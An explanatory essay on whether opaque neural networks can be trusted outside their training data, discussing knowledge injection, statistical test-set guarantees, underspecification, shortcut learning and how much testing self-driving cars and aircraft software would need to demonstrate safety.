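# Can black-box models be trusted to generalise, and does adding prior knowledge help?

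## The case against black-box models and the proposed remedy

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules. Many of these programs are black-box models, meaning that nobody, including their engineers, can follow how they arrive at an output, even when they predict well. Researchers disagree about how far to rely on black-box models in situations that the examples did not cover, especially where a mistake can kill. One popular answer is to give the model human knowledge, such as a law of physics or a traffic rule, as well as examples.

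Take a car with a forward camera and a neural network that decides from each image whether the car must stop. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by numbers called weights, and passes the result through a fixed curve to the next layer. A network for images can have millions of weights. To set them, engineers collect images, have people label each one "stop" or "drive on", and run an algorithm that nudges the weights until the outputs agree with the labels as closely as possible. This is training. In symbols, if f(x; θ) is the network's output for image x with weights θ, and a loss function ℓ scores how far that output lies from the label y, training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small:

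(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), summed over the n training images.

A model whose behaviour comes mainly from fitting of this kind is a data-driven model.

A big enough network can memorise its training images, so a small loss on them is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled images, called the test set, and count the network's errors on those. This measures generalisation, the ability to perform well on cases the network was not trained on, but only for images like the ones collected. If the engineers filmed one city in summer and the car then drives into a snowstorm, the images it sees will differ from those used in training and testing, which is called a distribution shift.

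The mathematics of training gives some reason to trust black-box models to generalise, but only under certain conditions. Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), in *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence*, list three assumptions under which the fitted function converges on the true one as examples accumulate: the choice of loss and network must not depend on the data, the number of examples must be very large, and the examples must be complete and free of noise. Developers with enough money and time can largely meet the second assumption, but they cannot fully meet the third for a subject such as street scenes, because no collection of them is complete.

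Prior knowledge is information about the task that does not come from the training examples. For example, a car's braking distance on a level road is roughly v²/(2μg), where v is speed, g is gravity and μ is the grip between tyre and road. At 50 km/h that gives about 14 metres for a dry-road grip of 0.7 and about 25 metres for a wet-road grip of 0.4. A network trained only on dry roads has no examples that show this difference, but any engineer can write down the formula. In *Informed Machine Learning*, von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) define knowledge more narrowly, as "validated information about relations between entities in certain contexts", which includes the traffic code but excludes an unchecked hunch. Knowledge injection means deliberately putting prior knowledge into a learned model. Other authors use integration, infusion or augmentation to mean much the same thing.

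### The argument in four claims

Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022) make the case in full in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, a survey for the German project KI Wissen ("AI knowledge"), which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action funded to develop ways of bringing knowledge into machine learning. Many of them work for car suppliers such as Bosch, Continental and Valeo. They say that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has succeeded but sacrificed interpretability, the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs. The resulting black boxes do not allow "easy and straightforward verification by humans". Labelled images of critical moments are also scarce, because they are too expensive or because staging such moments would be unethical. They propose filling the gap with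 existing knowledge, including laws of physics, databases of facts, common behaviour in given scenarios and counterexamples, and they expect this to produce sturdier models that generalise better to unseen cases and conform to principles of safe behaviour.

Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

1. People cannot inspect the model.
2. So they cannot check how it will behave in rare situations.
3. So nobody should trust it where errors are grave.
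4. Adding prior knowledge repairs this.

Despite the two "so"s, a reader can accept or reject each claim separately.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that deep networks tend to be too complicated for anyone to understand, but denies that engineers have to accept this. She finds that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures (this throat looks like that sparrow's throat) and add up the similarities. These networks are roughly as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. Her image example is identifying birds, which differs from deciding whether to stop in traffic. Still, if she is right, engineers have some choice about whether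 to use an unreadable network in a car.

Engineers can partly check a model they cannot inspect. Wörmann and colleagues observe that no real dataset will show the camera's own car about to hit somebody, and they recommend simulated scenes to fill the gap. An engineer can run these scenes through the network and record what it does without reading its weights. A readable model would help with situations nobody thought to simulate, but readability alone is not enough. Wörmann and colleagues weaken their own argument in their chapter on planning a car's path, where they describe classical, hand-built planners as usually modular and interpretable but also brittle, and say that deep learning has proven more robust to variations.

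Opacity doesn't automatically justify distrust either. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable, provided that other methods independently check its results. Philosophers have built accounts of trust around this possibility. Astronomers can spend months on such a comparison, but a car has to brake immediately, so its independent check, such as radar, must work at the same time as the camera.

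Adding prior knowledge might improve what a network does in rare situations, or it might make the network easier to interpret, and a method can achieve one without the other. In their survey, Wörmann and colleagues tend to treat these as the same benefit. They cite work by Chen and colleagues, who trained moving agents with a penalty for breaking social norms, such as passing too close to an object. The agents behaved more like people, needed less training and beat the comparison algorithm in most cases. Wörmann and colleagues conclude that such models become more interpretable, including to lay people. That does not follow, because a penalty during training changes the network's weights without making them easier to interpret.

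The same authors acknowledge that adding knowledge takes human labour and narrows the range of solutions that training can find, so they want the balance between knowledge and learning "chosen carefully". They also note that a driver may have to break a traffic rule to save a life. For example, a car that treats a solid line as uncrossable will not swerve over it to avoid hitting a child.

Better data is an alternative to adding prior knowledge. Wörmann and colleagues report a study in which Hasan and colleagues trained pedestrian detectors on some datasets and tested them on others. Given larger and more varied datasets, general object detectors outperformed specialised pedestrian detectors. The suggested explanation is that the usual pedestrian datasets contained too few people in too few poses, and the remedy was to train first on large general datasets and then on images closer to the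 target. This did not require anyone to interpret the network or write explicit rules. Better data does not help with scenes that no dataset contains, but the study shows that a model can fail on unfamiliar images for reasons other than a lack of explicit knowledge.

Conversely, someone who rejects the entire argument about inspection and trust can still want to add prior knowledge. Von Rueden and colleagues put the shortage of training data first among their reasons, followed by models that violate natural laws or regulations, and then the demand for interpretability.

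### What makes a model opaque

Complaints about black boxes often mix up several obstacles. Doboszewski and Elder summarise a distinction by Burrell (2016), who traces opacity to three sources: the scale and complexity of the model, the technical illiteracy of the person looking at it, and corporate or state secrecy. All three can occur in one car. The passenger lacks the training to read the network's code. The road authority might be able to read it, but the supplier keeps it secret. The supplier's own engineers have the training and can see every weight, yet they still cannot say why a certain image yields "drive on". A course would help the passenger and a disclosure law would help the authority, but neither would help the engineers. The argument for adding prior knowledge concerns the engineers' problem.

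Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if it is proprietary. Her example of a model that is secret but not complicated is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. She has evidence that its formula is not complicated, and a model of three short rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. Secrecy can be the worse obstacle for outsiders, because they may not even be able to submit test cases to a secret model, whereas they can see which variables go into an open but complicated one and study its parts. Rudin adds that secrecy encourages complexity, because competitors could easily reverse-engineer a very simple formula.

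A model's complexity also does not determine how opaque it is. Rudin describes a lending model made of hundreds of alternative conditions, any one of which suffices for refusal. An applicant needs to see only the condition that applied, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of overdue accounts. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a simple model is harder to interpret when its inputs do not correspond to human concepts. For example, a stopping rule that adds up weighted pixel values is very simple, but a reader learns nothing from the weight on the 40,000th pixel.

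This is partly why Rudin thinks interpretability can't have an all-purpose definition, since what counts as following the model depends on the field. She also distinguishes interpretable models from post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training to account for a black-box model's output. A heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output "stop" is one example. It doesn't change the network, and it may not match what the network computes.

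### Knowledge and data since the expert systems

The earliest systems, known as expert systems, followed hand-written rules supplied by specialists instead of learning from examples. Zhang and colleagues list DENDRAL (1965–1975), which worked out the structure of organic molecules, MYCIN (1971–1977), which diagnosed blood infections and prescribed antibiotics, and XCON, which configured computer hardware. People could read the rules, but most early systems were small and hard to put to practical use, and the approach struggled outside tidy, fully known settings.

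By the 1990s researchers were trying to combine hand-written rules with learning from examples. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) described the problems with using either alone. Hand-written rules have to be complete and correct, which they almost never are, and a large rule set becomes slow and hard to change. Their objections to learning from examples cover most of the present complaint about black boxes. Such learning handles uncommon cases badly, since even a large collection of examples may contain few or none of them, and trained networks are "often very difficult to interpret".

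Their system, KBANN, translates rules into a network and then trains it. Each conclusion becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a connection with weight 4, or −4 if the condition must be false. The unit has a threshold of 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must be true. For example, the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian, on the road, within braking distance, and not behind a barrier" has three conditions that must be true, so the threshold is 10. When all three are true and the pedestrian is not behind a barrier, the unit receives 12, which exceeds the threshold by 2 and gives an output of about 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one of the three is false, the unit receives 8 and the output drops to about 0.12. The network therefore starts by reproducing the rule, and training on examples then adjusts the weights where the rule is wrong or incomplete.

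Towell and Shavlik tested this on two problems of recognising sites in DNA. With few training examples, KBANN's error rate on test cases was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's. The gap shrank as training examples were added. With the largest training sets, KBANN was about four points better on one problem and two points worse on the other. For the second problem, they suggest that the rules contained too little information or kept the network from finding a better solution. The rules that helped most recognised none of the 53 positive examples when used alone.

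The result is good evidence that prior knowledge helps when data are scarce. It is weaker evidence about rare situations, because the test cases came from the same collections as the training cases, with no distribution shift. It also does not show that prior knowledge makes a network readable. Extracting comprehensible rules from the trained network was a separate step, which Towell and Shavlik left to other work.

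Deep learning then made much of this seem unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues report that a Microsoft network cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from about 50% in 2011 to 3.57% by 2015, below the human rate of 5.1%. The network worked from raw pixels, without help from experts on the subjects pictured. Weather forecasters, meanwhile, had never stopped combining data with prior knowledge. Von Rueden and colleagues trace the combination of statistical and physical models in forecasting back to the 1950s.

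Interest in hybrids returned as the weaknesses of deep learning became known. In 2019 von Rueden and colleagues grouped scattered research under the name "informed machine learning", which they defined as learning from data together with prior knowledge that exists separately from the data and is explicitly added to the process, at any stage from the training data to the finished model. The requirement that knowledge be added explicitly separates this approach from ordinary practice, since engineers have always used what they know to choose inputs and prepare data. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University called for a "third generation" of AI. In their scheme, the first generation is rule-based AI, the second is deep learning, and the third would combine the knowledge used in the first with the data used in the second to make AI explainable and robust.

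Their case against the second generation also includes the claim, stronger than any in the four steps above, that the black-box nature of deep learning is itself one cause of its poor generalisation. The evidence is a unit deep inside an image network that responded most strongly to a small patch of a bird's head. The network relied on that patch to recognise birds, so it misclassified doctored pictures of people, beer bottles and horses as birds when they contained a similar patch. This shows that the network had learned the wrong pattern, but not that opacity was to blame. The researchers found the faulty unit by looking inside the network, which would have made the same mistakes even if everyone had understood its workings from the start.

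## What good test results show, and what they leave open

An engineer can count a network's mistakes on a test without understanding how the network works. A proper count gives a mathematical guarantee about the network's future error rate. This guarantee is the same for a network with a hundred million weights as for a short rule, but it covers only cases of the kind the engineer tested.

### A guarantee that ignores the model's form

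Suppose engineers finish training the stop-or-drive network, freeze its weights and run it on n new labelled images. Write p for its true error rate, meaning the share of mistakes it would make over an endless supply of such images, and p̂ for the share it makes on the n test images. Each test image then works like the toss of a biased coin that lands "wrong" with probability p. Over many independent tosses the observed share rarely strays far from p, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how often it can:

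P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For a margin of one percentage point with 95% confidence, set ε = 0.01 and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

If the network errs on 3% of 18,400 test images, the engineers can be 95% confident that its true error rate lies between 2% and 4%. This means that of all the test sets of this size they might have collected, at most one in twenty would give an error rate more than one percentage point from the true one. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 26,500 images, but narrowing the margin to half a point at 95% confidence takes about 73,800.

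The formula doesn't use the network's layers or weights. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, states the result for every classifier and every source of examples. He also shows that an exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities gives tighter limits, especially when mistakes are rare. If the network makes no mistakes on 18,400 images, its true error rate is below about 0.016%, or one in 6,000, with 95% confidence. Showing that failures are much rarer than that requires correspondingly more test cases. Langford warns against the common method of taking the average error plus or minus two standard deviations. With no observed mistakes, that method gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model can never make one.

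Theorists have also looked for guarantees that can be calculated from the training set alone, without test images. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes the standard kind, in which the gap between training error and true error is at most on the order of √(w/n), for w weights and n training examples. Modern networks often have more weights than examples, and then the formula guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100%, which is true of any network. According to *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, such guarantees can require trillions of examples where thousands are enough in practice, so practitioners often do without them and certify their networks by testing.

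More recent guarantees replace the number of weights with the size of the file that remains after compressing the trained network. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the formula. If the compressed network takes up C bits, then with probability 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If a network is trained on a million images and can be compressed to 10,000 bits, its true error is, with 95% confidence, at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. The bound would be useless for a network with ten million weights stored uncompressed at 32 bits each. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who used such a bound, without interpreting any weights, to prove that a network with millions of weights errs on at most 16.6% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

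Neither kind of guarantee explains in detail what the network has learned. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* criticises the test-set guarantee for this, because it amounts to saying that the model does well on new data because it did well on held-out data. An engineer deciding whether to release the network can accept this as long as the guarantee's conditions hold. If they stop holding, she can't tell whether the guarantee's number still applies, however precise it is.

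### The conditions of the guarantee

The test cases have to be independent. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 18,400 images in about ten minutes, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the film provides far fewer than 18,400 independent test cases.

The engineers must also settle on the network before they learn anything about the test images. They can compare many finished networks on one test set with relatively few extra images. For 1,000 networks, they can allow each a 0.005% chance of a misleading score, so that the chance of any misleading score is at most 5%, and the formula then gives about 53,000 images. But the scores can become misleading if the engineers look at them, adjust the network and test again, because the new network then depends partly on the test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that a simple strategy that combines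 k models according to their scores on n test images can bias the result by as much as √(k/n), which is about 14 percentage points for 1,000 models and 53,000 images. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the same warning and offers a procedure for reusing a test set safely.

Reusing a test set seems to do little damage in practice. The ImageNet competition's test set has 50,000 images, and researchers have published hundreds of results on it and probably run thousands of further trials. Yet *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) cites replication studies in which the best models transferred "rather gracefully" to new images gathered from the same source by the same protocol. One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, is that the competing models resemble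 each other, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a lucky score. But Scorzato (2024) argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that, strictly speaking, a designer who has read a paper that used a test set should not use that set, since the paper may have influenced the design.

The last condition, that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, matters most for the argument about black boxes. Langford calls independent draws from one distribution the "only unverifiable assumption" in his theory. Test images from one city in summer support a guarantee only for that city in summer. Even that guarantee covers only the average error rate. If one test image in 200 shows a child running out between parked cars, the network can fail on every such image and still have an error rate of 0.5%.

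Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) explain in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that some combinations of circumstances are so improbable that no training image shows them, even when the training set comes from the right distribution. In those cases the output depends entirely on the model's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to continue patterns in one way instead of another. Engineers can't rely on the network's confidence to identify these cases. Many systems hand a case to a person when it lies close to the boundary between two answers, but Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that in a region without examples, the inductive bias also determines where that boundary lies. Scorzato cites work showing that the usual confidence score of a deep network tends to become more overconfident as inputs move further from the training data.

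### Why data cannot settle the rest

More data of the same kind does not remove this dependence. Suppose engineers measure a car's braking distance on a dry road at speeds v₁, v₂, …, vₙ and the results fit v²/(2μg) perfectly. Then every curve of the form

d(v) = v²/(2μg) + c(v − v₁)(v − v₂)…(v − vₙ)

also fits perfectly, whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero at each measured speed. Between and beyond those speeds the curves can differ as much as anyone likes. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, and Scorzato builds part of his case about the reliability of deep networks on it.

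The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, make this observation precise by counting cases. In an example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier mornings. There are 8 possible three-day histories and 128 possible prediction methods. For any method, sensible or silly, there is exactly one history in which it is right every day, three in which it is wrong once, three in which it is wrong twice, and one in which it is wrong every day. Averaged over all histories, every method is therefore wrong half the time. The same holds for classification. If oatmeal comes in eight kinds and the learner has tasted six, there are four ways the other two could turn out, and whatever the learner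 guesses, its average error over those four is one half.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, choosing the model with the fewest errors on held-out data has no more formal justification than choosing the one with the most. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) still argues that there is no prior basis for preferring one scientist's learning procedure to another's.

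The theorem's weak point is that it averages over every history with equal weight. This means that past mornings carry no information about the next one, so the theorem assumes a world in which nobody can learn anything. Wolpert answered that users of an algorithm must first show that it suits the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must justify the equal weights, and that he has not done so. A more modest theorem holds without the equal weights. It says that any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well, so every such method has an inductive bias, and no bias suits all situations.

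In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems share enough structure for one bias to serve many of them. They measure structure by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the data. The chance that a random string can be shortened by even 20 bits is less than one in 500,000, but real datasets can be shortened by far more, and neural networks favour compressible patterns. The researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into the shape of images and trained image-recognition networks on them. They proved that the networks generalised, although the tables contained nothing resembling a picture. Language models were also more likely to generate simple number sequences than complicated ones, even before training, when their weights were random.

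Wilson recommends a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions, in response to those who cite no-free-lunch as a reason to build specialist knowledge into every model. The field has moved away from such specialisation, from hand-designed features to networks specialised for images or text, and then to one general design, the transformer, for nearly everything. In the braking example, his approach means allowing all powers of v but penalising the higher ones more heavily, which steers the fit towards c = 0 and so towards the right curve for a dry road.

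Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that users of learning algorithms supply particular assumptions for a particular problem, and that the theory can then show that the algorithm does about as well as those assumptions allow. They find it highly implausible that users rely on a general assumption that the world is easy to learn. Goldblum and colleagues better explain why general-purpose networks work so widely, but an engineer who has to defend a specific car needs assumptions specific to that problem. Because nothing in the measurements showed that grip matters, the preference for simplicity selects the dry-road curve, which predicts far too short a distance for a wet road. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the no-free-lunch problem, which is whether a learner can do well on a given task, from failure on cases outside the distribution it learned from.

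### Equal scores, different behaviour

Underdetermination would matter little if ordinary training always produced much the same function. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To find such models, they repeated the same training with small arbitrary changes, such as a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random elements. They then stress-tested the models under conditions that the ordinary test leaves out.

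For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network first trained on a separate image collection, JFT-300M. One group of stress tests used the ordinary ImageNet test pictures with severe artificial damage. Another test, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

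| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images gave little or no indication of how well it would do on damaged ones, so picking the best scorer would have helped little or not at all there. On average, two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and about 51% of those in ObjectNet.

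These figures also limit the claim, because most of the failure was common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered their accuracy by 56 points on average, while they differed from each other by two or three points. No choice of seed would have repaired the shared failure. D'Amour and colleagues respond that changing the seed explores only a few of the models that would score equally well, so the spread between copies is a conservative indication of how much the ordinary test leaves undecided.

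Their medical examples are closer to the cases where errors are serious. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' results varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) could not easily explain the difference. Two copies' predicted probabilities matched the real frequency of disease almost equally well on the four familiar cameras, but differed in how well they matched it on the fifth. The evidence from a network for skin conditions is weaker. Of four skin types examined, only one showed variation that looked larger than chance would produce (p = 0.03), and four tests at that level would give at least one such result about 11% of the time by chance alone.

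Underspecification also occurs in models that are easy to understand. D'Amour and colleagues found it in a textbook epidemic model with three short equations. It has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and under 5% in the second. Prior knowledge solves the problem here, because doctors can measure how long patients stay infectious, and once D is known the case counts determine β.

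The other readable example is a set of 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Each used a different selection of gene variants from groups that tend to occur together. The models performed about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their ranking on that group only weakly predicted their ranking on people from other backgrounds (a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

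### When the test rewards the wrong pattern

In those examples, the ordinary test could not separate good models from bad ones. Bad models can even score higher if they use shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. Medical images contain many possible shortcuts because they often carry traces of what a doctor already thought.

D'Amour and colleagues cite a study by Winkler and colleagues (2019) in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The marks are informative because the surgeon may have known things that the picture does not show, so a network that ignored them would do worse on test pictures from the same clinics. In use, though, the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis before anyone has reason to draw a mark.

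A model can score well on a test by relying on a shortcut, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 lesions, 100 are cancerous, and there is ink around 90 of the cancers and 45 of the harmless lesions. The rule "ink means cancer" classifies 945 of them correctly. Hoeffding's inequality applies to this rule like any other, and a larger test set from the same clinics would only make the engineers more certain of the 94.5%. If there were no ink, the rule would call every lesion harmless, missing all 100 cancers while still being right 90% of the time. Testing on unmarked pictures would reveal the problem, but somebody would first have to suspect the ink. Researchers have proposed a more general defence, which is to collect data in several settings and keep the patterns that hold in all of them.

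A model can score just as well without some other shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them agreed closely with human ratings (correlations between 0.87 and 0.90). The team then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. In some versions these ratings followed the real share of women in each profession quite closely (a correlation of 0.7), and in others much less (0.3). Engineers could therefore keep a version that relies less on the stereotype, provided they test for it, whereas they would have to change the data to fix the skin network.

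### Larger models and more varied data

The BiT column in the table is evidence that a larger network and more training data help. Blurring lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 66 points and BiT's by about 35, and BiT got twice as many ObjectNet pictures right. D'Amour and colleagues cite several other studies in which larger models trained on more data did better across a wide range of stress tests, and these gains roughly tracked their gains on ordinary tests. BiT had both a bigger network and more data, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Copies of BiT also still differed from one another, and on pictures with changed contrast they varied more than twice as much as copies of ResNet-50. These measurements date from 2020, and models have become much larger since, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current system fails.

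Data-driven models do not always fail outside their training data, and Wilson gives examples of networks succeeding well away from it. One estimated the angle of a face at 60 degrees after training only on distant angles, because it had learned to treat faces at similar angles as similar even when their pixels had little in common. Language models trained to continue text can forecast numerical series about as well as models built for that purpose. An engineer cannot tell from these successes whether a particular network will recognise a pedestrian in a snowstorm, but could find out by testing it in snow. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists poor transfer to the real world among the standing criticisms of benchmarks. When the change in conditions is known, the remedy is to test under the new conditions.

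A stress test is itself a test set, so the same guarantee applies to it. With 18,400 independent images of snowy streets, engineers can estimate a network's error rate in that kind of snow to within one percentage point, without knowing how the network works. They can also pay for tests at night, in fog and with unfamiliar cameras, but they can only test conditions they think of.

How well a model performs under conditions engineers cannot list depends on which of the many models with equally good test scores training happened to produce. D'Amour and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because if many models score the same on the ordinary test and only some behave well elsewhere, engineers may be able to steer training towards the better ones without losing any accuracy.

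## Why safety-critical uses demand more evidence

An error rate counts all mistakes equally. Two networks can each be wrong on one image in a thousand, one because it brakes for shadows and the other because it misses cyclists. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore define safety as reducing both expected harm and engineers' uncertainty about outcomes whose probability is unknown. Training can help reduce expected harm if the loss function penalises dangerous mistakes more heavily. Reducing the uncertainty is harder because the worst outcomes are usually also the rarest, and a test may contain none of them.

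### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were so high that this chance fell below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so a clean record rules out such values with 95% confidence. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

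For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same calculation gave the upper limit of one in 6,000 on the error rate after 18,400 test images without an error. The rule holds only when there are no failures. With one failure, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and with two it rises to about 6.3.

Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone takes 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

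Cars have an easier target, but showing that they meet it still takes a lot of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Deaths will eventually occur, and they increase the mileage required. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it with 95% confidence.

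Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the corresponding claim about injuries. A fleet can therefore have a convincing record on injuries long before it has one on deaths.

California's rules require much less driving than either. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that makers of ordinary-sized driverless vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy. If nobody is hurt in 50,000 miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6,000 injuries per 100 million miles, nearly 80 times the rate for human drivers. Testing on this scale can expose a bad system but cannot show that a system is as safe as a human driver.

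### Why more testing does not solve it for aircraft

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concluded that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability that aviation requires. They took a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies of the system at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

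Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around this. The first is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program they analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the team would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

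The other way is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Testing also can't show that failures are independent at the level aviation needs. If joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none. The same problem applies to a car that uses radar to check its camera. Engineers can multiply the two failure rates only if no condition, such as heavy snow, tends to make both sensors fail together.

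Butler and Finelli saw two options, to accept a lower standard of reliability or to give up on measuring it by experiment, and liked neither. Their arithmetic was about conventional software, in which people can read every line, so the problem with rare failures is not specific to neural networks. But engineers can gather other evidence from readable code, by reviewing it or proving properties of it.

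Other specialists in software reliability reached a similar view. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. Yet *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that, according to the same standard, such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

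### How far earlier evidence can shorten the test

The rule of three ignores what engineers usually already know about a system from simulations, analysis of the design or the record of an earlier version. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that detail. Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues at City, University of London, have worked on a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement of belief and assumes the worst case for whatever is left unspecified.

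Suppose the engineers want to show that the failure rate per mile is at most p. Before the test they are prepared to say, with probability θ, that it is no higher than some much better value ε. The least favourable belief consistent with that statement puts probability θ on exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the system is unacceptable but hardest to catch. After n miles without failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then

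θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Take p as the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε as a hundredth of that.

| Belief before the test that the system reaches ε (θ) | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Good earlier evidence can cut the driving by three-quarters, while someone who starts out sceptical needs more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. In the last row, an engineer who is already 95% sure needs no test at all, which is dangerous if that 95% is not justified. For the aviation target, even a 90% prior belief that the system is a hundred times better than required still leaves about 750 million hours to fly.

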